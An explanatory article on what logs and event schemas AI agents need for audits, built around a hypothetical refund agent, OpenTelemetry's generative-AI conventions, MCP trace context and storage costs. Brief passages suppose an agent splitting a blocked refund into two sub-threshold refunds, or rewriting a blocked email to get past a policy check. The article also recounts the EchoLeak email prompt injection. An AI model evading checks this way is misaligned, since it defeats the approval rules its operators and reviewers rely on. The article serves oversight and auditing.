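# Event schemas for logging language-model applications and AI agents

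## What is recorded when a language-model application runs

An event schema is an agreed list of the event types that a software system logs and the fields that each record must or may contain. An event is a dated record of something that happened while the software ran. Operators of ordinary web services have long kept such logs, but applications built on large language models, which produce text in response to text, need to record more. Their behavior depends on the wording of the prompt, the documents that the application adds to it, and the completion, which is the output the model returns. Many of these applications are also agents, in which the model can make a tool call, a request that other software run an action such as a database query or a payment. When a payment turns out to be wrong, the people who investigate it weeks later often have little besides the log to work from.

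### A £180 refund

A customer writes to an online retailer's support agent and asks for a £180 refund on an order. The application retrieves the refund policy and gives it to the model along with the customer's message, and the model proposes a refund. A guardrail, which is an automatic check on an input, an output or a proposed action, compares the proposal with the retailer's rules. Staff must approve any refund above £100, so the guardrail sends this one to a staff member, who approves it. The refund tool then issues the payment, and the agent replies to the customer.

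The retailer is invented, but the arrangement is common. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work suited to agents, and lists "authorizing large refunds" as an action that should trigger human oversight. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises letting an agent read data on its own but requiring stricter approval for financial transactions.

| Time | Event | Span (parent) | Fields it needs |
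|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Customer's request | s1 (none) | account; message text |
| 14:02:11 | Policy retrieval | s2 (s1) | search query; document and its version; passages returned |
| 14:02:12 | Model call | s3 (s1) | versions of model, system prompt and tools; settings; full input; completion, with proposed call c1: refund £180 on order 5512 |
| 14:02:15 | Guardrail decision | s4 (s3) | call c1; rule and its version; verdict: pass to a person |
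| 14:06:31 | Approval | s5 (s4) | call c1; staff member; decision; what the staff member saw |
| 14:06:32 | Tool execution | s6 (s5) | call c1; tool version; arguments; status; payment reference |
| 14:06:34 | Reply | s7 (s1) | model and prompt versions; text sent |

The system prompt in the third row is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Each row describes a span, which is a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. The seven spans together form a trace, the full record of one request. They share a trace identifier, so one search finds the whole refund even if the guardrail and the payment software run on different machines. The parent column shows which operation caused each one. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation of an open-source project for recording how software runs, calls a span without a parent the root, which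 marks where the request began.

The proposed call has its own identifier, c1, so that each check can be matched to the right payment. Suppose the guardrail had blocked the £180 refund and the model had then proposed two refunds of £90, each below the threshold. The trace would now hold three proposals. If the software files every check and every payment directly under the customer's request, the parent links do not show which verdict belongs to which payment, so the reader needs the call identifier. The payment reference identifies the payment in the retailer's accounts, where somebody can confirm that the money moved. If the staff member does not approve until the next morning, in a process that starts a new trace, a link has to connect the two traces.

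The middle rows should not be merged into a single "refund approved and paid" entry, because proposal, approval and execution are separate events, and any of them can occur without the next. In OpenAI's software for building agents, for example, the model decides that an action is needed, and the run then pauses until someone approves or rejects it. The same software by default runs guardrails alongside the agent, so a verdict can arrive after the model has started its answer. An investigator therefore needs timestamps on both the check and the payment to tell whether the check came first.

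### The investigator's questions

*Auditing*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, lists seven questions for an ordinary audit log to answer, including what happened, when, who initiated it and on what. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which restates a US government security control, requires the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event and the identities involved. An accurate log line could satisfy most of both lists by recording that at 14:06:32 the support agent's service account called the refund tool for order 5512 and the call succeeded, but it would not show why the agent issued the refund.

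For an agent the questions have to start earlier and go on longer.

| Question | Field that answers it | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | customer account | whether the request came from the buyer's account |
| What did the model see? | full input; policy version | whether the model misread the policy or had an old one |
| What did it propose? | tool call with arguments | whether the model or later software set the amount |
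| Which check ruled? | rule, version, verdict | whether the check allowed the refund or never ran |
| Who approved? | staff member, decision, call identifier | whether the refund broke the £100 rule |
| What ran? | arguments at execution | whether the tool paid the amount that the staff member approved |
| What changed? | payment reference; order state before and after | whether a retry paid the customer twice |

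In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state that a machine-checkable rule is undecidable (⊥) if any field needed to check it is missing from the record of every step that could supply it. An auditor then cannot determine whether the rule was followed or violated. For example, checking the rule "a refund above £100 needs prior approval by a member of staff" requires the amount, the approver, the time of approval and the time of payment. The paper concedes that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. A retailer with ten million refund events and no approver field cannot check the £100 rule on any of them, and logging ten million more without that field will not help.

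They also distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, from fidelity, the share of required fields preserved for each action. A log that lists every database call without the queries and results has perfect coverage but is close to useless. Logs can also omit retries. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If only the final email is logged, an auditor cannot tell whether the first draft passed the check or the agent rewrote it to get around the check.

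A reader of the log cannot easily tell a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open measurement problem. An easy partial remedy is for guardrails to log an event when they allow an action as well as when they block it.

### Three kinds of cause

Answering the seven questions gives a sequence of events, but explaining that sequence takes more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most developed account of what else is needed. It borrows from aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and it sorts those causes into three groups. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next: training data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the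 model's input and carries out its tool calls. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear request, an unavailable tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible course of action or carry it out. The paper uses "cognitive errors" as an analytic label, without assuming that a model has a human-like mind.

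Suppose the retailer finds that the customer's order was past the return deadline. The system prompt may have told the model to side with customers in doubtful cases (system). The search may have returned last year's policy, which had a longer deadline (contextual). Or the model may have had the right policy and date but compared them incorrectly (cognitive). The £180 payment looks the same from outside in all three cases, and several causes may apply at once. Ezell and colleagues warn that the line between system and contextual causes can blur, and they care more about finding something to fix than about classifying the cause correctly.

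Their three kinds of evidence correspond to these causes only in part:

- **Activity logs** hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. User prompts and retrieved material bear on context, while the system prompt and scaffolding logs bear on the system. The model's responses, its written reasoning and the log's timestamps and identifiers help with all three kinds of cause.
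- **System documentation and access** covers change logs, configuration and, in serious cases, access to the same model version so that investigators can run the incident again.
- **Tool information** covers each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what errors arose, and the tool's state before, during and after use. It bears on context.

Written reasoning is the most contested item. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Ezell and colleagues also want it retained, but note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. In the refund case, reasoning that reads "the deadline is 60 days" would be a good lead, but the version number of the retrieved policy would be better evidence.

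Without such material, investigators may be unable to explain an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data with a malicious email. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

### Why versions belong in every record

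The model call in the refund example includes the versions of the model, the system prompt and the tools, plus the settings. A case from spring 2026 suggests that these details are worth recording. Users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had sat idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words, and a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop. The API, through which other developers call the models directly, was unaffected.

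Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague decline. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug alone. A log with "Opus 4.6" as its only version field would show the same version on 3 March and 5 March, although the default effort had changed in between. The bug also shows why the record should hold the input that the application actually sent. A stored copy of the conversation could contain reasoning that was no longer in the model's input.

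Version fields are small because they can point to a change log kept elsewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what the change log should contain. In its hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version served that channel at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads in many organisations. A version number in the refund log is of little use if the retailer has since overwritten the prompt it refers to, so the change log has to last at least as long as the events that point to it.

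### Debugging traces and audit records

Developers already collect traces to find faults. An audit record may carry the same fields, but other people read it, to judge what happened. According to Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, developers want detailed steps and exceptions, while auditors want permissions, policy versions and retained decisions. A person affected by an action may want only the action itself, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and a route for contesting an action in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and because they saw only public material, undisclosed controls may exist.

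The two also differ in how much data an operator may discard. For debugging, an operator may discard most of it. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that in a high-volume system, 1% of traces or fewer can represent the rest very accurately. A 1% sample works well for learning how long a typical refund takes, but poorly for investigating one refund, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being included. Software can instead wait until a trace is complete and keep all those that contain an error, but it would not keep the mistaken refund on that basis, because every span in its trace ended normally. Only a rule that keeps every trace with a payment in it would reliably save this one. OpenTelemetry also advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data.

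Privacy is another reason to leave some data unrecorded. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an assistant for scientific computing that always reports usage counts to its operator but sends traces, which include prompt text and tool arguments, only for users who have opted in. If the software cannot read a user's setting, it sends no traces. This seems right for improving a research tool, but if the same rule applied to refunds, a customer's privacy setting could remove the evidence of what the model proposed. A retailer could reasonably split the record, keeping identifiers, versions, amounts, verdicts and approvals for every refund and storing the text of the conversation separately, with tighter access and its own deletion date.

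An audit record, by contrast, has to be complete for the actions it covers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes to make it complete by design, with one evidence record for every decision, to which each enforcing component adds whether the decision took effect. Recording every action need not slow the system much. Nian and colleagues report that a checkpoint that intercepts tool calls before they execute and writes a signed record of each added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. A complete record must also be protected from deletion. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with five partner agencies on AI agents. TechInformed reports that the guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it.

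Debugging traces and audit records also differ in how long they are needed. A debugging trace is no longer needed once the fault is fixed. Open Security Architecture's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, a copy of another US government control, has the organisation set a retention period for audit records based on investigations, legal needs and other outside demands. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an inquiry opens. They suggest longer periods from the start for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions, which would include a refund agent.

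Where to set these limits depends on the type of application. A consumer chatbot may only reply, but it collects very private text, and disputes depend on the exact words. Disputes over a document assistant, which searches a company's mail and files, depend on what the model retrieved and whether the user had a right to see it. Customer-service agents like the retailer's depend on guardrail verdicts and approvals. Coding agents can propose so many commands in an hour that a person's approval of any one of them may mean little. When an agent hands part of its task to other agents, there can be several answers to who requested an action, recorded in the logs of several companies.

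## OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording model and tool calls

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields on a span. Without them, one company might name a field `model`, another `llm_name` and another `engine`, which makes it hard for an investigator to search the logs of all three. The conventions for generative AI are probably the closest thing the industry has to a common event schema for model and tool calls, but they are unfinished, and their default settings leave out much of what the refund investigation needs.

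OpenTelemetry began in 2019, when two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged. Developers build it into their programs to produce traces, logs and metrics, which they can send to whichever analysis product they choose. In May 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, "graduated" it, meaning that the foundation considers it ready for widespread use. By then, more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies had contributed, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

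OpenTelemetry's older conventions describe web requests and database queries, and a field such as the HTTP method means little for a model call. The project therefore formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group at first wanted only to make different libraries report the model name, response time and amount of text in the same way, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a history by the database company Greptime. An early edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* encouraged developers to try the conventions in "limited non-critical workloads".

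The scope then grew with almost every release. Version 1.37 changed how a span holds the conversation. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and the details of tool calls, 1.39 covered tool servers, 1.40 introduced a span for document searches, and 1.41 added workflows and a count of the tokens a model spends on reasoning. This history matters when reading old traces, because a trace from software that predates version 1.40 may have no search span even if a search took place.

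### The model-call span

Developers rarely write these spans by hand. An instrumentation library wraps the model provider's client software and creates a span each time the application calls the model. For OpenAI's Python library, switching this on takes one line of code. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that the library should fill in. In spring 2026 the main ones were:

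| Field | Example | Level | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | required | separates model calls from searches and tool runs |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `openai` | required | names the service, as far as the library can tell |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | `gpt-4o` | conditionally required | the model the application asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | recommended | the model that answered |
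| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_5j66…` | conditionally required | connects the turns of one conversation |
| `gen_ai.request.seed` | `100` | conditionally required | makes a rerun more likely to give the same result |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` and similar settings | `0.0` | recommended | how much chance entered the choice of words |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `stop` | recommended | why the model stopped writing |
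| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | `100`, `180` | recommended | how much text went in and came out |
| system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions | full text | opt-in | what the model saw and wrote |

Many hosting companies offer other firms' models through an interface copied from OpenAI's, so a library may write `openai` in the provider field when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry allows this and suggests using the model names and the server address as a check.

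The two model fields differ because developers can request a model by a short name, and the provider then chooses which dated version answers. If the provider points the short name to a newer version, only the responding-model field shows the change. Neither field would have helped much with the Claude Code complaints, and the list has no field for reasoning effort or the system prompt version.

A library fills in the conversation identifier only if it has one readily available, for example when the provider stores the conversation. An application that manages its own history, as the retailer's might, has to add the identifier itself. Otherwise the customer's earlier messages are in separate traces with nothing to connect them.

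Temperature and related settings control the randomness of the output. Engineers call them sampling settings, but they are unrelated to trace sampling. The finish reason records why the model stopped: `stop` means that it finished, `length` that it reached its token limit, and `tool_calls` that it requested a tool. Token counts measure text in words and pieces of words. A sharp fall in input tokens halfway through a conversation suggests that the application has cut something from the model's input, although the count alone doesn't identify what was removed.

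### What the defaults leave out

The third column of the table uses the four levels that *Attribute requirement levels* defines for all OpenTelemetry conventions. Every library must fill in a required field, and users cannot switch it off. A conditionally required field is required when its stated condition holds, such as "if the request includes a seed". Libraries should include a recommended field by default if they can get it efficiently, but may leave it out for reasons of speed, security or privacy. An opt-in field appears only if the user turns it on, and a library without a setting for it must leave it out.

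These levels apply to the writers of instrumentation libraries. They don't require a retailer to keep any data, and when sampling drops a trace, the required fields are lost with it.

The opt-in level is for fields that take a lot of resources to collect or that carry a security or privacy risk. For a language model, this includes nearly all the text. The results below show how the conventions handle the seven questions from the refund case.

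| Question | OpenTelemetry field | With default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | conversation identifier; no field for the customer's account | the identifier, if the library has it |
| What did the model see? | system instructions, input messages, search query, retrieved documents | the number of tokens |
| What did it propose? | output messages | that it asked for a tool |
| Which check ruled? | none | nothing |
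| Who approved? | none | nothing |
| What ran? | tool name, call identifier, arguments | the name and identifier, without the amount |
| What changed? | tool result | whether the tool reported an error |

With the defaults alone, the retailer could show that a model stopped to request a tool and that the refund tool then ran as call c1 without an error. The log would omit the £180, the order number, the policy text and the staff member's name. Under the test that Nian and colleagues propose, the rule about refunds above £100 would be undecidable for every refund in the log.

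The default record is less complete when a proposed tool call is blocked. The call identifier is a recommended field on the span for a tool that runs, but the model's original proposal, with its identifier and arguments, is in the output messages, which are opt-in. If a guardrail stops a £5,000 refund, the tool never runs, so there is no tool span. The default record then contains a finish reason of `tool_calls` but no details of the proposed refund.

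The defaults still make sense for an engineer who wants to know which calls are slow, failing or expensive and doesn't need to read customers' messages.

### From one event per message to whole messages

Before version 1.37, libraries that captured text wrote a separate event for each message. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* defined five event types: system, user, assistant and tool messages, plus a "choice" for the model's answer. This works well for a single question, but many applications resend the whole conversation with every call because the model does not store previous calls.

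In a chat with a system prompt and ten questions, the first call produces three events, for the system prompt, the question and the answer. The second produces five and the tenth produces 21, for a total of 120 events in a conversation of 21 messages. Greptime says the change was made because longer conversations filled the log with small events that were hard to search and match up.

Version 1.37 put the text of each call into three fields instead, for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. The same chat now produces ten records. They still repeat the earlier text, so the change saves little storage, but each record holds the whole input to one call. OpenTelemetry also requires the messages to be in the order the application sent them. An investigator can compare one call's input with the next and see what was dropped, as the earlier reasoning was in the Claude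 Code bug.

Libraries may truncate or filter the messages they log, and OpenTelemetry does not require them to indicate that they have done so. A sentence missing from the log may therefore still have reached the model.

### Agents, searches and tools

A model call is only one step in the refund. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span named `invoke_agent`, which covers the agent's whole run and records the agent's name, identifier and version. The version field can help supply what the model-call span leaves out. If the retailer raises the agent's version whenever it edits the system prompt, the tools or the settings, an investigator can use the version to look up all three in the change log.

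The same span has a kind, which records whether the agent runs inside the application (`INTERNAL`) or in another service (`CLIENT`). The retailer may see only a remote agent's request and answer, because the steps in between run on someone else's machines. Version 1.41 added a separate span, `invoke_workflow`, for software that follows a fixed sequence of steps. This distinction matters when assigning blame, because a developer chooses the order of steps in a workflow, while the model chooses it in an agent.

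The span for a document search records which data source the application searched. If the user opts in, it also records the query and the documents returned, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score. The specification does not include a document version, so last year's refund policy and this year's could look the same in the log if the retailer overwrites the file and keeps its identifier. Adding the version to the identifier would easily distinguish them.

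The span for a tool run is named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. Application code often runs the tools, and automatic instrumentation may miss these runs, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the spans themselves. If they don't, a tool can make a payment, for example, without a tool span to record it.

With these names, the refund looks like this:

```
handle_message (SERVER)                         customer's request
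└── invoke_agent refund-agent (INTERNAL)
    ├── retrieval refund-policies (CLIENT)      finds the policy
    ├── chat support-model (CLIENT)             proposes call c1: refund £180
    ├── refund_limit_check (custom)             verdict on c1: pass to a person
    ├── staff_approval (custom)                 staff member approves c1
    ├── execute_tool issue_refund (INTERNAL)    runs c1
    │   └── tools/call issue_refund (SERVER)    payment server's own span
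    └── chat support-model (CLIENT)             writes the reply
```

This tree is flatter than the table in the previous section, where the check was a child of the model call and the payment was a child of the approval. It follows Greptime's sample traces, which place model calls and tool runs side by side under the agent. Because the tree is this flat, the retailer needs to write the call identifier c1 on its guardrail and approval spans as well.

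Those two spans are custom because the spring 2026 conventions define no operation for either. Developers have proposed a guardrail span, but for now each company invents its own fields for the verdict, the rule and the approver. The conventions do include an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation. That event suits a program that grades answers for relevance, but a score does not show whether anything stopped the payment.

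### Joining the agent's record to the tool server's

The innermost line of the tree comes from another machine. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an application to call tools that a separate server provides. MCP spread fast in 2025, but the agent's software and the tool server produced separate traces with no link between them.

Trace context, a small piece of data sent with the call, solves this problem. Before sending the request, the agent's software writes a string named `traceparent` into the message's `_meta` field, which MCP reserves for metadata. The string contains the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that made the call. The server reads the string, gives its own span the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as its parent. Once both sides send their spans to the same database, the payment server's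 work appears under the refund tool, as in the tree.

Web services usually put this string in an HTTP header. MCP calls do not always use HTTP, because a tool server can also be a program on the same computer. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that the `_meta` field works in both cases. The Model Context Protocol project has since standardized the key names in a document of its own, to keep developers from adding their own prefixes. A server that checks only for `traceparent` would miss a key named `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, for example.

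According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the official MCP package for Python has built-in support for passing trace context, while version 1 needs patches to its internal code. If the link fails, an investigator could match the client and server spans by hand, using timestamps and the session identifier and request number that the conventions include in MCP spans.

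Overlapping instrumentation can record the same tool call twice. If one library traces the agent's tools and another traces MCP, a single refund could appear as two tool runs, and a reader might conclude that the retailer paid twice. Under the conventions, the MCP library should therefore add its fields to the existing tool span instead of creating a second one.

Trace context helps least when the server belongs to another company. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, considers separate traces useful when different teams manage the two sides. If the retailer's payment provider keeps its own logs, the retailer holds only its half of the trace. The provider can use the shared identifier to find the other half, if it agrees to look and has not yet deleted it. The retailer should also check what it puts in the `_meta` field, which can carry `traceparent` and "baggage", a set of labels that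 the application chooses. A customer number in the baggage goes to the outside server with every call. Matching the two halves would show that the records belong together, but not whether the agent had authority to request the payment.

### Three ways to treat the text

An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* let libraries capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn this off, citing concerns about privacy and data size. Under the later specification, libraries should leave the text out unless the user asks for it, and the user has three options.

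**Leaving content out** is the default because OpenTelemetry regards instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive and often large. It also mentions storage cost, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Keeping this default prevents a company from leaking conversations through its traces, but it also means the company can't retrieve them from the traces in a dispute.

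Applications can record the messages sent to and from a model on the call's span, alongside the model name and timing, where they are most convenient to read. OpenTelemetry considers this option best when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the trace storage complies with them, such as in testing before release. However, anyone who can open the trace can read the conversation, and long messages may exceed the database's limits.

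**The application can store the text elsewhere** and keep only a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems where volume is a concern or the data is sensitive, because the outside store can have its own access controls. This would give the retailer the split record described earlier, with the reference joining its two parts.

The specification does not yet define a format for content references and has a "TODO" where the definition should be, so each company designs its own. An outside auditor who receives a trace will need a written explanation of how to follow the references, as well as a login for the store that holds the content.

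For companies that store the text externally, OpenTelemetry describes a hook, a function that the application supplies and the library runs on each model call. The hook receives the messages and the span, and can upload the text and write the reference to it on the span. It should run even when sampling discards the span. Because the reference is then lost, the hook should save the trace identifier with the text. The hook may also alter the messages, which makes it a natural place for redaction. If the application stores the altered version, the record needs to note the redaction, because an investigator will be reading text that differs from what the model received.

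Tool arguments and results have their own opt-in fields, but leaving these off does little to protect payment details if message capture is on. After a tool runs, the application usually passes the result back to the model, so the input messages of the next model call include both the proposed call and its result. In the refund tree, the input to the final `chat` span would probably contain the £180 and the payment reference. These details would help an investigator, but a privacy officer might not expect them to be recorded there. Full capture also takes a lot of storage, because every model call records the conversation so far again.

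Some companies capture the text at a gateway, a server through which all of an organisation's model calls pass. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that records each model call and MCP tool call as an OpenTelemetry span and shows prompts and responses only to people in approved roles. Developers only have to point their software at it. But a gateway cannot record steps that bypass it, such as a refund check that runs inside the retailer's own application.

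### Adopting the conventions now or waiting

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative-AI conventions from its main collection to a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 21 August the repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. On 8 October, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a Taiwanese practitioner's guide to monitoring agents, still described the conventions as not formally stable.

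The first reason to wait is that field names have changed. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells existing libraries to keep producing the old format, from version 1.36 or earlier, unless the user opts in to the new one. The project's own library for OpenAI's software gained support for version 1.37 only after December 2025, and only as an option. Two parts of one company can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and write different field names. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on one name will miss data recorded under the other and show no error message. An investigator who searches for all calls to one provider may likewise mistake an incomplete result for a complete one.

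More changes are likely. The new repository had 123 open issues in late May, according to a listing of OpenTelemetry's code. Support for the separate event that carries full message text varies between programming languages. Instrumenting a framework takes a lot of engineering time, and a company that starts early may have to redo some of the work.

Instrumenting a framework may be getting easier. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described tests in which a team of AI agents inspects a framework, plans the instrumentation and writes it. A program named Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

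Supporters of immediate adoption argue that the main ideas are stable even if the names are still changing. Greptime calls building on the conventions a reasonable bet and notes that Datadog, a large monitoring company, already reads the newer format. Wang also recommends adopting them, with the version pinned and tested. Both have a commercial interest in adoption, since Greptime sells a database for this kind of data and Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that produces it.

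A retailer can translate a renamed field years later with a short script, but it cannot recover a refund amount it never recorded. For the translation to work, audit records kept through several versions of the conventions should include the version the software used when it wrote them.

Some developers record data under both the old and new names for a time. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes that the AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, write the `gen_ai` fields alongside its older fields until a later release removes the older ones. Duplicating short fields such as the model name takes little extra storage, but duplicating the full text of every prompt would take far more.

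## What it costs to store every prompt, worked through for one agent

Each model call resends the earlier conversation. An agent that logs every prompt in full stores another copy each time, so a run with twice as many calls can produce almost four times as much logged text.

Suppose the opening prompt, including the system prompt and tool definitions, is b tokens long. Each call adds k tokens, made up of the completion and the tool result or user message that follows it. The record of call number i then holds b + ik tokens, and the records of n calls together hold

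nb + kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

A log that stores each piece of text only once holds b + nk. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same n(n + 1)/2 growth for the bill from the model provider, which charges for every input token.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, with an opening prompt of b = 10,000 tokens and k = 2,000 tokens added per call. The first record holds 12,000 tokens and the last holds 210,000. Across all 100 records, the opening prompt takes up 1 million tokens and the growing conversation 10.1 million, for a total of 11.1 million. Storing the same text once would take 210,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, the full records take up 44.4 MB, about 53 times the 0.84 MB needed to store the text once.

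Short tasks hardly have this problem. The retailer's refund agent calls the model twice, so with the same b and k, storing its prompts in full would take 26,000 tokens, and storing only the new text would take 14,000.

### Measurements from real agents

Coding agents sometimes make 100 calls in a run, but most of their sessions are much shorter. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 43 developers. The average session had 84 model calls and the median about 16, because a few very long sessions raised the average. When the context grew between calls, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex, close to the 2,000 assumed above.

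The models' input totaled 54.9 billion tokens across all sessions. After the opening prompts, users and tools supplied only 0.43 billion tokens of new text, and the models wrote another 0.19 billion. The input was nearly 90 times as large as all this new text combined. The developers were recording their own daily work, so other teams may see a different ratio.

A long opening prompt can fill a log even in a short run. In one run that *TokenCast* (2026) describes, an agent answered a question about documents on its first call but failed to save the answer because a file with that name already existed. It needed five more calls to replace the file and check the result. The first call's input was 129,714 tokens, and six copies of it, one per call, account for 778,284 of the run's 787,465 tokens.

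Storage also depends on the agent framework. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight frameworks the same model, tools and tasks, and measured how much data each left on disk. Among the five that saved data and answered every question correctly, the average ranged from 0.32 MB to 5.10 MB per task. In a harder test, the agent reread a 2 KB status file 200 times, about 0.4 MB in total. LangGraph, which saves the full history at every step, left 323 MB on disk.

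Tracing added only 0.1% to response times in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026). Traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27.46 MB. The spread can be much wider in production. At a company that uses an agent to prepare supply-chain quotes, Yu and colleagues found a median of 715 KB per task, but one task produced 131 MB. An operator that plans storage around the median task can run out of space.

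### The bill for 10,000 runs a day

At 10,000 runs a day, the example agent produces 444 GB daily if it logs every prompt whole, or 8.4 GB if it logs only new text. Cloud companies offer two main places to store this data, log services and object storage. A log service indexes records for searching and charges mainly when they arrive. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* price list and Google Cloud both give a rate of $0.50 per gigabyte. Object storage holds files without indexing their contents and charges by the month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists a monthly rate of $0.020 per gigabyte for the standard class, and its hourly rate for the archive class works out to about $0.0012 per gigabyte a month.

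| | Whole prompts | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| Text per day | 444 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Log ingestion, per day | $222 | $4.20 |
| Scan for sensitive data at $0.12 per GB, per day | $53 | $1.01 |
| Object storage holding one year of text, per month | $3,241 | $61 |
| The same year of text in the archive class, per month | $194 | $3.70 |

These figures leave out free allowances and fees for reading the data back. Google bills by the binary gigabyte, which is 7% larger than the decimal one used here, so its charges would be slightly lower.

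Even the larger bill is small next to the cost of running the agent. Zhu and colleagues put the average call at $0.11 at list prices, so a million calls a day would cost about $110,000. Sending every whole prompt to a log service would add 0.2% to that.

The duplicates do make the log more expensive to search. CloudWatch charges $0.005 for each gigabyte a query scans, according to AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*, so searching a month of whole prompts once costs about $67, compared with $1.26 for only the new text. For logs that a company must keep for years, the article recommends moving them to object storage. In July 2026, AWS announced another option, in which CloudWatch Logs itself moves rarely read data to cheaper tiers (*Amazon CloudWatch Logs announces intelligent tiering for storage*).

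Splitting the text into small files can cancel some of the savings. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes, so saving each call's new text as its own file would cost $5 a day, while storing that day's 8.4 GB for a year costs only about $2. According to its *Amazon S3* price list, AWS bills each file in several cheaper storage classes as at least 128 KB, and one call in the example adds only 8 KB. Writing each run as one 0.84 MB file avoids both problems. The cheaper classes also have minimum storage periods of 30 to 180 days, so a company that deletes a customer's text after a week still pays for the rest of the period.

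### Storing identical text once

To avoid saving duplicates, the software computes a fingerprint of each piece of text, a short value that is always the same for identical text and in practice never the same for different text. If the store already holds text with that fingerprint, the software writes only a reference to it. Yu and colleagues applied this to data saved by seven frameworks, moving every text longer than 1 KB into a shared store. The data shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed the restoration tests.

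Ordinary compression reduced LangGraph's log from 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, while fingerprints reduced it to 0.50 MB. But an investigator would have to unpack the whole archive to read one message, and compression doesn't reduce the ingestion charge. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a customer pays to ingest 30 GB of logs and to store the 6 GB that remain after compression.

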